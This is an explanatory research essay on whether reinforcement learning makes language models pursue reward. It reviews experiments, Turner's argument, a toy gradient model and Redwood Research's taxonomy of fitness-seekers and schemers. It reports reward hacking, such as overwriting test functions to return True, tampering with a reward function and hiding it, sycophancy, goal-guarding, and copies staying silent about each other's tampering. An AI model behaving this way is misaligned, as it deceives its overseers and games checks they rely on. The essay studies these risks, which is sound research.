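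We therefore need to measure how far the written plan drives the answer. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 on documents about an invented world, where dispatchers choose crews for trading ships by following a set of rules called the Charter. They then gave the model reinforcement learning with GRPO on tasks where the Charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest, and tested it on tasks where the two conflicted. In the tests, the model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway, so something other than this written reasoning settled its choice.

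### Planning inside a network trained without a model

A network can also plan without writing anything, and model-free training can teach it to. The evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained networks on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, and the networks behaved as if they were planning. For instance, they played better when they had extra time to compute before moving. But enough learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

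Bush and colleagues trained one of these networks on 250 million moves and then looked inside it. The network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board. From those numbers, they trained probes to predict whether and from which side the agent would next step onto the square, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Each had just 160 parameters, so it was probably too small to work out the agent's future moves itself. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that would not work. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes matched its later moves better and better as the network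 kept computing.

To find out whether the agent was following these plans, they built levels with a short and a long way to the same result. The agent normally takes the short way. They then edited its activations, writing "never" into the squares of the short route and a direction into the first square of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size in random directions. These were the success rates over 200 levels of each type:

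| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer path | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the longer way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits gave very uneven results, so the gap sizes are approximate, but the pattern holds in every layer. The plan representations appeared during training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it rests mainly on individual examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

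In Sokoban, then, the network learned to predict because predicting helped the agent win, even though the learning rule itself makes no predictions. Whether an algorithm is model-free is therefore weak evidence about whether the trained system plans. A language model might also consider what a grader will accept without writing about it.

### What documents about reward hacking teach a model

Besides tests and marking schemes, pretraining text includes research papers and blog posts about systems that exploited their reward functions. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on such documents is enough to change its behaviour (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

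Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of fictional documents. The "pro" set, of 149.9 million tokens, described a world in which Claude aims to maximise its reward above all else and always exploits flaws in the grader. In the world of the "anti" set, of 92.3 million tokens, Claude never does so, Anthropic's training environments are secure, and following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Both sets used the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained examples of a model doing it. The team trained several pretrained models of different sizes on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing product review from a list of specifications. The models could think in a scratchpad, and were told in the prompt that it was hidden from oversight.

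These were the rates of reward hacking, and of reasoning about maximising reward, in the largest model of the series and in a base version of Haiku, Anthropic's small model:

| Model | Documents | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | none | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest | pro | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Largest | anti | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | none | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku | pro | 7.2% | 4.5% |
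| Haiku | anti | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Bigger models showed larger increases in reward-seeking reasoning. The effect on behaviour was less regular. The pro documents did not raise reward hacking in the second-largest model, and the anti documents did not lower it in the smallest, which struggled to stay on task. After training on the anti documents, the largest model reasoned more about reward but cheated less, as one would expect if it had come to believe that honest work earns the most reward.

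Hu and colleagues next gave the Haiku models a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answer. They then gave the models coding problems along with the grading script, which had a flaw that let a submission replace the test function. The model trained on the pro documents tried this in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the model trained without documents, and was the only one to succeed. In one transcript, it examined the script in its scratchpad, noted that nothing protected the test function, and submitted a function that always returned True. The pro documents also made the model more likely to agree with a user's stated politics, even when it had to answer without reasoning first.

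Attempts to overwrite the tests, the worst of these behaviors, fell to zero or close to it after more realistic training, either on example conversations or through reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Small increases in reward hacking remained, as did some of the effect on political flattery, though Hu and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be noise.

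In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained their models on examples of helpful answers until hardly any reasoned about reward. They then trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment whose grader accepted both honest solutions and cheats that were technically correct. All the models learned to cheat more, but those that had earlier read the pro documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents still had an effect after the training on helpful answers, but it became visible only with reinforcement learning.

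Hu and colleagues stress that this work was preliminary. They added a very large amount of text on one subject at the end of pretraining, and the documents made the models somewhat less capable. The documents also described Claude by name, so the models may have been acting out a description of themselves rather than applying general knowledge about graders. Researchers have since used such documents to instill beliefs in models, and *Social Priors* (2026) lists reward models and graders among the usual subjects.

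### Later experiments with text about AI

If fictional documents can shift a model's behaviour, ordinary pretraining text about AI might do so too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's stories and well in the other's. All four models then answered thousands of questions on subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown, each with one good and one harmful option.

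The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on little text about AI, 51% for the one trained on extra stories of bad behaviour, and 9% for the one trained on extra stories of good behaviour. After all the models had the same further training on conversations and preferences, the model trained on stories of good behaviour still chose the harmful option 9% of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, against 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and choosing between two options is very different from acting as an agent over many steps.

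OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice's stories, either good or bad, and then put them through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On Tice's own questions, the differences were in the expected order but smaller. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on good and bad stories mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, including coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, there was no significant difference on average. The stories dealt mainly with deception, power-seeking and the like, so it remains unclear whether the effects of text about graders would persist through such training.

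Findings on timing also differ somewhat. Tice and colleagues found that adding the stories only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attached first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents and found the effect weaker when the reflections were added only then.

Baines and colleagues showed that a small change in later training can override what a model learned from documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Zhipu AI, on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured saving money cut this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the Charter about equally often in conversation, so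 asking them what they valued would not have revealed the difference.

### A model-free rule outside, a planner inside

During reinforcement learning, a model can respond to a change in the grader before any update reflects that change. Suppose that halfway through training, a developer adds a time limit to the Fibonacci tests and mentions it in the prompt. Updates alone would weaken recursive answers only after the model had submitted some and they had timed out. But the model can read about the limit, predict the timeout and write a loop on its first attempt. If the loop passes, the update also reinforces any sentence in which the model worked out what the grader would do.

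What a model learned beforehand affects which reasons reinforcement learning rewards. In Hu's last experiment, every model had the same grader and learning rule, but those trained on documents about a reward-maximising Claude ended up reasoning more about reward. Those documents were far more concentrated than anything in a normal corpus, and none of these experiments measured how strongly ordinary pretraining text shapes the reasons that reinforcement learning later rewards.

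## The argument that trained agents do not pursue reward, and what pretraining does to it

In a 2022 essay, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. Many people assumed that it does, partly because a standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward signal. Turner was thinking mostly of agents that start training with no knowledge of the world, whereas language models already know a great deal when reinforcement learning begins. In December 2025 he revisited the essay, kept its main conclusions and withdrew one of the arguments for them.

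### The argument of 2022

Turner was writing about what he called a reward optimiser. Like most well-trained agents, a reward optimiser earns a lot of reward, but it would also reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. An agent can be a reward optimiser without having an explicit idea of reward.

Turner first argued that a policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action. Similarly, someone going out for pizza with friends has many thoughts on the way, such as that the shop is nearby or that it is time to take out a wallet. The pleasure of the first bite makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. Turner later softened his claim about updates a little, because they can also create new computations.

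On this account, reward is an event in training that the agent need not value or even know about. Suppose a designer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press adjusts the robot's network. The presses strengthen routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, that alone gives it no reason to press the button itself, because all its decisions so far have been about rubbish.

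An agent could still come to value reward if it already thought about reward and acted on those thoughts, since success would then strengthen them. Turner called this the most direct route to a reward optimiser, but he didn't expect an agent to have such thoughts early in training. He saw no more reason to expect the robot to reason that tidying up will lead to reward than to expect a robot in a blue room to reason that tidying up will make the wall blue. He expected the agent to have other aims by the time it could understand its own training. A robot that wanted the room tidy could foresee that pressing the button would make it want button presses instead, so it would avoid pressing it, much as people avoid a drug they expect to become addicted to.

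Turner also disputed two common reasons for expecting trained agents to optimise reward. One is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which no real agent does. A person who has never taken cocaine doesn't cross the world to get it, however rewarding it would be, and a robot that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

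The other reason to expect trained agents to pursue reward is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of it. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce animals that set out to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

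In a 2023 note, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He had already written in 2022 that pretraining a language model first would change the agent's initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

### Where critics disagreed

The most important objection is that Turner's prediction is wrong even if his account of the update is right. Once an agent understands its situation, the rule "do what I expect to earn reward" will usually score slightly higher than the rule "do the task", because graders are never perfect. For instance, people who rate answers have tastes, and a model can cater to them on nearly every question. On this view, ordinary samples already contain small differences between pleasing the grader and doing the task, and their effects accumulate over many updates, so the agent doesn't have to stumble on anything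 unusual.

Turner answered that a higher score is a reason to expect an outcome but doesn't describe a path to it. He imagined an agent that has earned 1 point for each raspberry in training and could now go through a maze to reach a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, no update can teach it to want blueberries. If it understands how updates work, it may stay out on purpose to keep its liking for raspberries. Critics found this odd, because an agent that can predict how an update would change it can presumably predict the 100 points too, and an agent that plans for reward would go and get them.

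Much of this dispute depends on how closely the grader's reward matches the task. If the two matched in every situation the agent met, an agent that cared only about the task would lose no reward, and that aim could survive any amount of training. An answer key for mathematics problems comes close to this. Unit tests and human raters produce mismatches in ordinary work, so an agent cannot avoid them the way Turner's agent avoids the maze.

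Critics also thought the argument would wrongly rule out what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned. GPT-3 began as random numbers, with no thoughts about the meanings of words for training to strengthen, yet it came to use meanings. Turner pointed out that text prediction gives a network an exact correction for every token, which reinforcement learning does not. He added that training builds whatever the agent needs to tell good actions from bad ones. An agent in a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, but it has no use for a representation of where in a computer's memory the reward is stored. That seems right for the maze, but when a language model writes code, which answer succeeds often depends on what the tests check. By the same reasoning, training could well build representations of the grader.

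The pseudonymous writer gwern went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement led a forum user to ask for proofs, or failing that experiments, that would settle when reward is the optimization target. gwern's main argument was that a model-free rule can train a system that is itself model-based. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the experimenter sometimes switches which one. If the left lever is rewarded at first, a simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull it, and after a switch keeps pulling it until many more updates have undone the habit. A network trained with the same rule, but with a memory and its own recent rewards as input, pulls the wrong lever only a few times after a switch before changing over, although its weights stay fixed.

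The network with a memory has learned to track which lever gives reward and to choose accordingly. So a learning rule with no representation of reward can produce a system that pursues reward. This is an easy case, though, because the network receives its rewards as input and tracking them is the whole task. A language model doesn't normally see its score during an attempt, although it may see test results when it runs its code.

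Turner and gwern also disagreed about planning programs. MuZero, for example, explicitly computes expected reward and uses it to pick moves. Turner agreed that a program optimises reward if it works mostly by searching directly on reward. He denied that this describes AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, because AlphaZero judges most positions with a learned value function. Past rewards shaped that function, but it may track something that merely went along with winning, such as capturing pieces. gwern answered that the value function is only a shortcut. With enough search, AlphaZero reaches positions where the game is over, and the actual result corrects the function's mistakes. gwern also noted that such programs will give up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, which a program that pursued territory would not do.

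MuZero fits gwern's answer less well than AlphaZero does, because it has to search with a model it has learned instead of the actual rules. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) shows that this model doesn't generalise well to evaluating policies it has not seen, which limits how much planning can improve MuZero's play. More search brings MuZero closer to the reward its model predicts, but that prediction may be wrong in unfamiliar positions. MuZero therefore seems to pursue predicted reward. Similarly, a language model that tried to please its grader could aim only at what it believes the grader will accept.

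### Turner's reassessment in 2025

By 2025 users had often seen language models cheat on tests, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. He replied that it didn't, because "reward hacking" had covered two things since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. One is specification gaming, such as the three-line cheat in the Fibonacci task. The other is optimising the reward signal, which means trying to raise the number for its own sake. An agent might do this by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value, or by searching for the strange input that gets the highest score from a particular reward model. Editing the score file in the Fibonacci task would also count.

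Turner thought basically everything people had observed was specification gaming. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut more corners than any other model he had used, but he did not count that against his argument.

The line between the two isn't always clear. If a developer asks for a faster function and the model overwrites the timer to show zero, the timer could count as something the grader reads or as part of the grader. Some readers who accept the distinction think recent models are somewhere in between. In coding work, these models seem to pursue solving the task, but "the task" has come to mean whatever gets marked as solved.

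Turner divided his 2022 position into three claims: reward is not by definition what a trained agent optimises, reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise the reward signal. The first two are about concepts, so evidence about cheating has little bearing on them. The third is a prediction. He still stands by it, but he now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

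He gave several reasons. Pretrained models have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward, and they may act it out once they see themselves as clever AI systems. He also thinks it would be easy to make a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps by telling a model to be one. He admitted that in 2022 he hadn't fully understood that language models arrive at reinforcement learning already "literate". The robot in the blue room had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model may have them from its first attempt.

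He doesn't think such thoughts are enough to show what a model wants. When a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it might be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, imitating text about AI, pursuing some other goal that reward would serve, or valuing reward itself. He also concedes that nobody has experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering, where a model chooses actions because they maximise reward.

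### Two predictions

Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He would accept that he was wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication showed a trained system that met all of these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between raising the reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without raising the signal, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
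- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward and without training on examples of reward maximisation.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, manipulating stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding unintended ways to complete the task isn't enough.

A stricter prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, fails only if a system meets the conditions above and there is also evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories about AI. That evidence could come from replicating the result on a model that had never seen text about AI, showing that the behaviour persists after removing stereotypes of badly behaved AI by a method that earlier work has found reliable, or credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

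A system that chose reward over the task in half of its opportunities would alarm most people, but it would not refute either of Turner's predictions. The same is probably true of a model that always worked out what its grader accepts and supplied exactly that. Such a model would be seeking reward without ever tampering with the reward signal, although one could argue about whether some of its answers deceived the grader. Both predictions could therefore be correct even if outcome-based training makes models pursue the grader's approval.

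### Evidence from reward tampering

Turner's claim about trained systems relies on *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The paper tests whether a model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its own reward.

"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" trained a model on a series of tasks in which the available cheats became steadily more serious. In the early tasks, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics or flattering a user's work. Later, it could earn reward by editing a checklist to mark unfinished work as done, at first with a nudge from the user and then against its instructions. The last task, used only as a test, gave the model access to a mock-up of its own training code and asked for an unrelated change. The model could rewrite the function that computed its reward. It had a hidden space to reason in, and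 its prompt encouraged it to work out how to score highly.

The model trained on all the earlier tasks rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. In 7 of those, it also hid the tampering. A version trained only to be helpful, without the series of gameable tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to cheat in the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training to the gameable tasks did not prevent it.

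Turner gives the figure as 8 in 33,000 trials, but the study's count of tampering is more than five times that. He may have had in mind the 7 cases in which the model also hid what it had done. The correction hardly affects his conclusion, because the corrected rate of 0.14% is far below 70%, and the rate stayed that low even with a prompt that pointed the model towards reward.

The study shows how far a habit of cheating carries over to an opportunity the model hasn't met before, but it can't show what would happen if training rewarded tampering, because the model never trained on the last task. If the researchers had trained on that task, the baseline model would have produced no tampering for the algorithm to reinforce in 100,000 attempts, while the model that had learned to cheat would have produced an example about once in every 730.

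### A toy model of the starting probability

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every response is in one of two modes. In the grader-focused mode, the model works out what the grader will accept and aims at that. In the ordinary mode, it just does the task. A single adjustable number θ sets the probability p of the grader-focused mode:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

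The ordinary mode passes with probability q and the grader-focused mode with probability q + Δ, so the average reward is

J = (1 − p) q + p (q + Δ) = q + pΔ

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives the gradient:

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)Δ

Each update moves θ by this amount times a learning rate η. If p is tiny, the push is tiny too, however large the advantage Δ, because the grader-focused mode almost never turns up in the samples. Measured in units of 1/(ηΔ), the time to go from a starting value θ₀ below zero to p = 0.5 is

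T = e^(−θ₀) − e^(θ₀) − 2θ₀

When the starting probability p is small, this is roughly 1/p. With a learning rate of 1 and an advantage of ten percentage points, one unit is ten updates.

A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the model's output probabilities change, where an ordinary gradient measures it by how much the weights change. In this model it cancels the factor p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate and the time is just the distance from θ₀ to zero. The two methods give very different times:

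| Starting probability | Time to p = 0.5, ordinary gradient | Time to p = 0.5, natural gradient | Expected appearances in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | about 1,010 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.005 | about 210 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 0.01 | about 108 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.073 | about 18 | 2.5 | 730 |

Under the natural gradient, a mode that starts with a probability of one in a million takes only three times as long to learn as one that starts at one in a hundred. But this assumes that the algorithm knows the average push exactly, and in practice it must estimate the push from samples. A one-in-a-hundred mode has an even chance of appearing at least once in about 69 responses, while a one-in-a-million mode needs about 693,000 for the same chance and has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000. No policy-gradient method can reinforce a mode that is missing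 from its samples. These figures quantify Turner's 2022 point about the robot.

The row for 0.005 uses the rate at which the largest model in Hu's experiments reasoned about reward without the documents about a reward-maximising Claude, and the row for 0.073 uses its rate with them. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, and writing about reward is not the same as aiming at it. Both figures are still thousands of times higher than one in a million. In the toy model, the documents would have cut the time to reach even odds from about 210 units to about 18.

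The calculation leaves out a lot. Real models don't have a single switch with one probability for all tasks, and a prompt that mentions tests will make thoughts about tests more likely. Updates that strengthen other habits will also change p. The formula omits sampling noise, which can outweigh a small advantage for a long time.

Most importantly, the toy model takes Δ as given. If thinking about the grader doesn't raise the pass rate, Δ is zero and p stays where it started, however much the model knows about graders. If such thinking uses tokens and incurs a length penalty, Δ is negative and the mode dies out. Δ also shrinks as developers repair the tests or as the model gets better at doing the task.

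### What literacy changes

According to the old exploration argument, training cannot strengthen a thought that the agent never has. The argument still works for a robot trained from scratch, but it is weak for a language model that was pretrained on text about reward, and Turner no longer relies on it for such models.

Reward-seeking doesn't follow from this. The grader-focused mode also has to score better than just doing the task, on enough of the training tasks to outweigh the noise. Even then, the updates might strengthen many narrow habits, such as checking small values of n, without strengthening any general tendency to consider what a grader will reward.

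Turner's point about selection also still holds for pretrained models, because training strengthens whatever goes along with reward. One model may reason about the tests because the user asked for code that passes them, and another because passing is its end goal. If both write the same reasoning and the same function, the update reinforces the same text in each.

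## Different motivations that earn the same reward

Because identical text gets an identical update whatever the motive behind it, the reward doesn't determine which motives training will produce. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model to narrow down the possibilities. It treats training much like natural selection, in that a motivation persists if the behaviour it causes gets it selected.

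### The path from an action to influence

Mallen and Shlegeris reason about cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside a language model that influence what it does. A cognitive pattern can be as narrow as a habit of checking small values of n or as broad as a desire to score well. It has influence in deployment if it still helps to choose the model's actions once the model is doing real work. To predict which patterns get that far, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Simplified for a coding task, the main path is:

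actions → correct code → tests pass → reward → stronger pattern → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

A model can be motivated by any point on this path. A model that wants correct code has a goal near the start, and the later steps usually follow. A model that wants power in ten years has a goal at the far end, so it needs everything before that to go well. Both have a reason to write code that passes. Developers also inspect a trained model before they release it, so a pattern that looks dangerous may not survive even if it earned high reward.

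Three main kinds of patterns in the graph are highly successful. Fitness-seekers aim at selection itself, or at something just before it, such as reward. Schemers aim at something that being selected would later make possible. Kludges are mixtures of motivations that aim at earlier points in the graph, such as passing a familiar kind of test or pleasing the user, and that together happen to score just as well. In training, all three would cheat wherever cheating earned the most reward. A model that wants the intended result can match their scores only where the grader accepts nothing less than that result.

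### Carlsmith's categories

Much of the vocabulary comes from earlier work. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He called a model a training-gamer if it understands the process that evaluates it and deliberately aims to do well by that process. He compared such a model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of trying to make good widgets. An engineer who just likes good reviews corresponds to terminal training-gaming, where the evaluation is an end in itself. An engineer who wants good reviews in order to get a raise and a nicer house corresponds to instrumental training-gaming.

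Carlsmith coined the term "reward-on-the-episode seekers" as another name for terminal training-gamers. An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to care about consequences. If a grader scores each coding problem separately, the episode is one problem, and nothing that happens next week affects the update. A model that wanted as much reward as possible over all time would not qualify, because it might play along now to gain power and collect more reward later. Carlsmith would count that as scheming, his term for instrumental training-gaming in pursuit of power. Other instrumental reasons, such as wanting high scores so that its developers get a raise, are possible but seem far-fetched.

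He also described two kinds of model that don't aim at the evaluation. A training saint pursues what the grader rewards, such as gold coins. A misgeneralised non-training-gamer pursues something that merely coincided with it, such as gold objects of any kind. If coins are the only gold objects in training, both models collect them, but the second will turn to gold cupcakes when those are easier to reach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case, in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level and learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

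Reward-seeking covers training-gaming both for reward's own sake (terminal) and as a means to another goal (instrumental). Carlsmith accepted Turner's point that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition make reward a model's goal, but still thought it natural to take the possibility seriously, because a model that understands its situation and aims at reward will tend to get it.

### One task, seven motivations

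Suppose a model has to write a function that converts the dates in a customer's file to a standard format. A test script checks 40 dates and gives a reward of 1 if the function converts all of them correctly. The tests are thorough, so only a proper function will pass. At least seven different motivations would lead a capable model to write a proper function.

The model might want the customer to end up with correct dates, which is the intended result. Or it might want the task to count as solved, which here requires the tests to pass. A model with this second motivation could sincerely describe itself as helpful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) extends the list of fitness-seekers, and one of its cases is an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned from training that users want whatever earns reward.

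A reward-on-the-episode seeker writes the function to get the 1. A closely related motivation is to want each individual action reinforced. In reinforcement learning, the update to an action at step t depends on its return, the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the only reward is a 1 at the end of the attempt and there is no discounting, every action has a return of 1, so a return-on-the-action seeker behaves like a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The two can differ if an overseer also scores single steps, for example by giving a bonus for a sensible choice of date library. That bonus counts toward the return of the step that chooses the library, but not toward the return of later steps. Redwood Research considers return-on-the-action seeking less plausible when an action is a single token, because the model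 has so little room to compute anything about that token's return.

The model might instead want to be deployed. Such a deployment influence seeker writes the function because a failure would weaken the patterns that make it up. It would give up reward if a high score seemed likely to get it withdrawn from deployment. Even within training, maximizing expected reward isn't always the surest way to be selected, because when PPO or GRPO clips an update, a very high return strengthens a pattern no more than a fairly high one.

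A schemer might want as many paperclips as possible over the next century. It reasons that training changes models that score badly, so it writes a good function to keep its goal intact until it has more freedom. Carlsmith calls this goal-guarding and doubts it would work reliably, since training keeps adjusting a model even when it scores well.

Finally, the model may have no overall aim, only a set of habits that can earn the same reward of 1. It might recognise a date problem, pick the library that usually works, test a few awkward cases and stop when the output resembles output that passed before.

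Redwood Research mentions another possible motivation, wanting to score higher than the other attempts at the same problem. GRPO gives a successful attempt more credit when fewer of the others succeed, so a model that could sabotage attempts that would otherwise succeed would gain from doing so. But attempts normally run separately and can't interfere with each other.

### When grading stops

Now suppose a company uses the model at work. The same request arrives without any tests, and a few hundred entries look like 03/04/2025, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. Nobody will look at the file for months. The seven motivations lead to different predictions:

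| Motivation | Likely behaviour with no grader |
|---|---|
| The intended result | Uses the customers' countries to settle the ambiguous dates, and lists any it can't settle |
| The task counting as solved | Picks one reading for every date, produces a tidy file and reports success |
| Reward on the episode | Does what a grader would probably check, if it acts as though one might exist; otherwise its other motivations take over |
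| Reinforcement of each action | Much the same, with each step concerned only for its own reinforcement |
| Being deployed | Works well enough to keep its place, and may hide mistakes that could cost it that place |
| A long-term goal, through good scores | Works well until it sees a safe chance to advance the goal |
| None, only a patchwork of habits | Repeats what worked on similar files, and may not notice the ambiguity |

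The row for reward on the episode is the hardest to fill in, because the model's behaviour depends on how it treats a small chance of being graded. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that this attempt will be graded. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that weights its desire for reward by that 1% from one that considers only the cases in which it is in training. The first would mostly act on its other motivations, good or bad, while the second would behave as if it were being graded, however unlikely that seemed. Training should favour the second a little, because a model that wrongly concludes it's outside training may slack off and lose reward. This pressure is weak if training tasks never look much like real work.

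Differences between fitness-seekers matter more when one copy of a model supervises another. Suppose the supervising copy sees the other tampering with a log. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would probably report it, because it expects a reward for accurate reports and has no interest in the other copy's reward. A model that wants to be deployed might keep quiet if a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies. A schemer would have a stronger reason to keep quiet if the other copy shared its long-term goal.

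Mallen's later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that fitness-seekers are generally safer than schemers because their goals are less ambitious and developers may be able to satisfy them with few resources. But a model that tries to do well only where someone might check is a poor choice for work that is hard to check, such as safety research. Episode length also matters, because a model that treats months of deployment as a single episode has time to pursue reward by means that would be useless in a ten-minute task.

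### Why training can't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking

Suppose two models both work out what the 40 tests cover and write the same function. One wants the reward for its own sake, and the other wants it to protect a long-term goal. They get the same reward and the same update, and more training examples of this kind wouldn't make them easier to tell apart. The models' own explanations don't help much either, because a schemer like the second model has a reason to give whichever explanation the developers prefer.

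To tell these motivations apart, a developer has to change what the model can gain. Carlsmith discusses honest tests, in which developers offer a model a real opportunity and truthfully describe the consequences. For example, they could give it control of its own reward in an isolated system. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the maximum reward, even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards, because it doesn't care about anything after the episode. A schemer may decline because it has more to lose.

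A refusal is therefore ambiguous, because we would expect one from a schemer, a model that wants to be deployed or a model that wants the intended result. A reward-seeker might also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer and expects the developers to step in before it gets anything. Training models to refuse may teach reward-seekers to distrust such offers without removing their desire for reward. Redwood Research worries more generally that developers who keep training away visible reward-seeking will end up with models whose motivations are harder to see.

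### Arguments for expecting one motivation over another

Since the scores don't separate these motivations, predictions about which one training produces rest on other considerations. Mallen and Shlegeris call these implicit priors.

Simplicity seems to favour fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks. Training reinforces a single aim that applies to every task more often than a habit that applies only to some, such as one for handling dates. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a motivation to seek reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. If the motivation's initial frequency is plotted against task diversity on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the conditions where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

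Applying the earlier sigmoid calculation to several patterns at once shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a habit useful on one kind of problem starts at 1% and general reward-seeking starts at 0.01%. If both raise the pass rate equally, the habit needs about 108 units of training to reach even odds and reward-seeking needs about 10,000. With K kinds of problem, each habit is reinforced by only 1/K of the training, so the habits need about 108 × K units, while reward-seeking is reinforced by all of it. Reward-seeking therefore reaches even odds first once there are more than about 93 kinds of problem. If it starts ten times rarer, that threshold is about ten times higher.

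This assumes that reward-seeking learned on one kind of problem carries over to the others, and that thinking about the grader helps equally on all of them. The second assumption is doubtful where the grader is an answer key. On the other side, however, the original behavioral selection model left out what *Physics of RL* calls learnability, which is that performance improves faster under some motivations than others. A model that reasons explicitly about reward may do badly at first but look for new ways to score, and it may apply what it learns on one task to the next.

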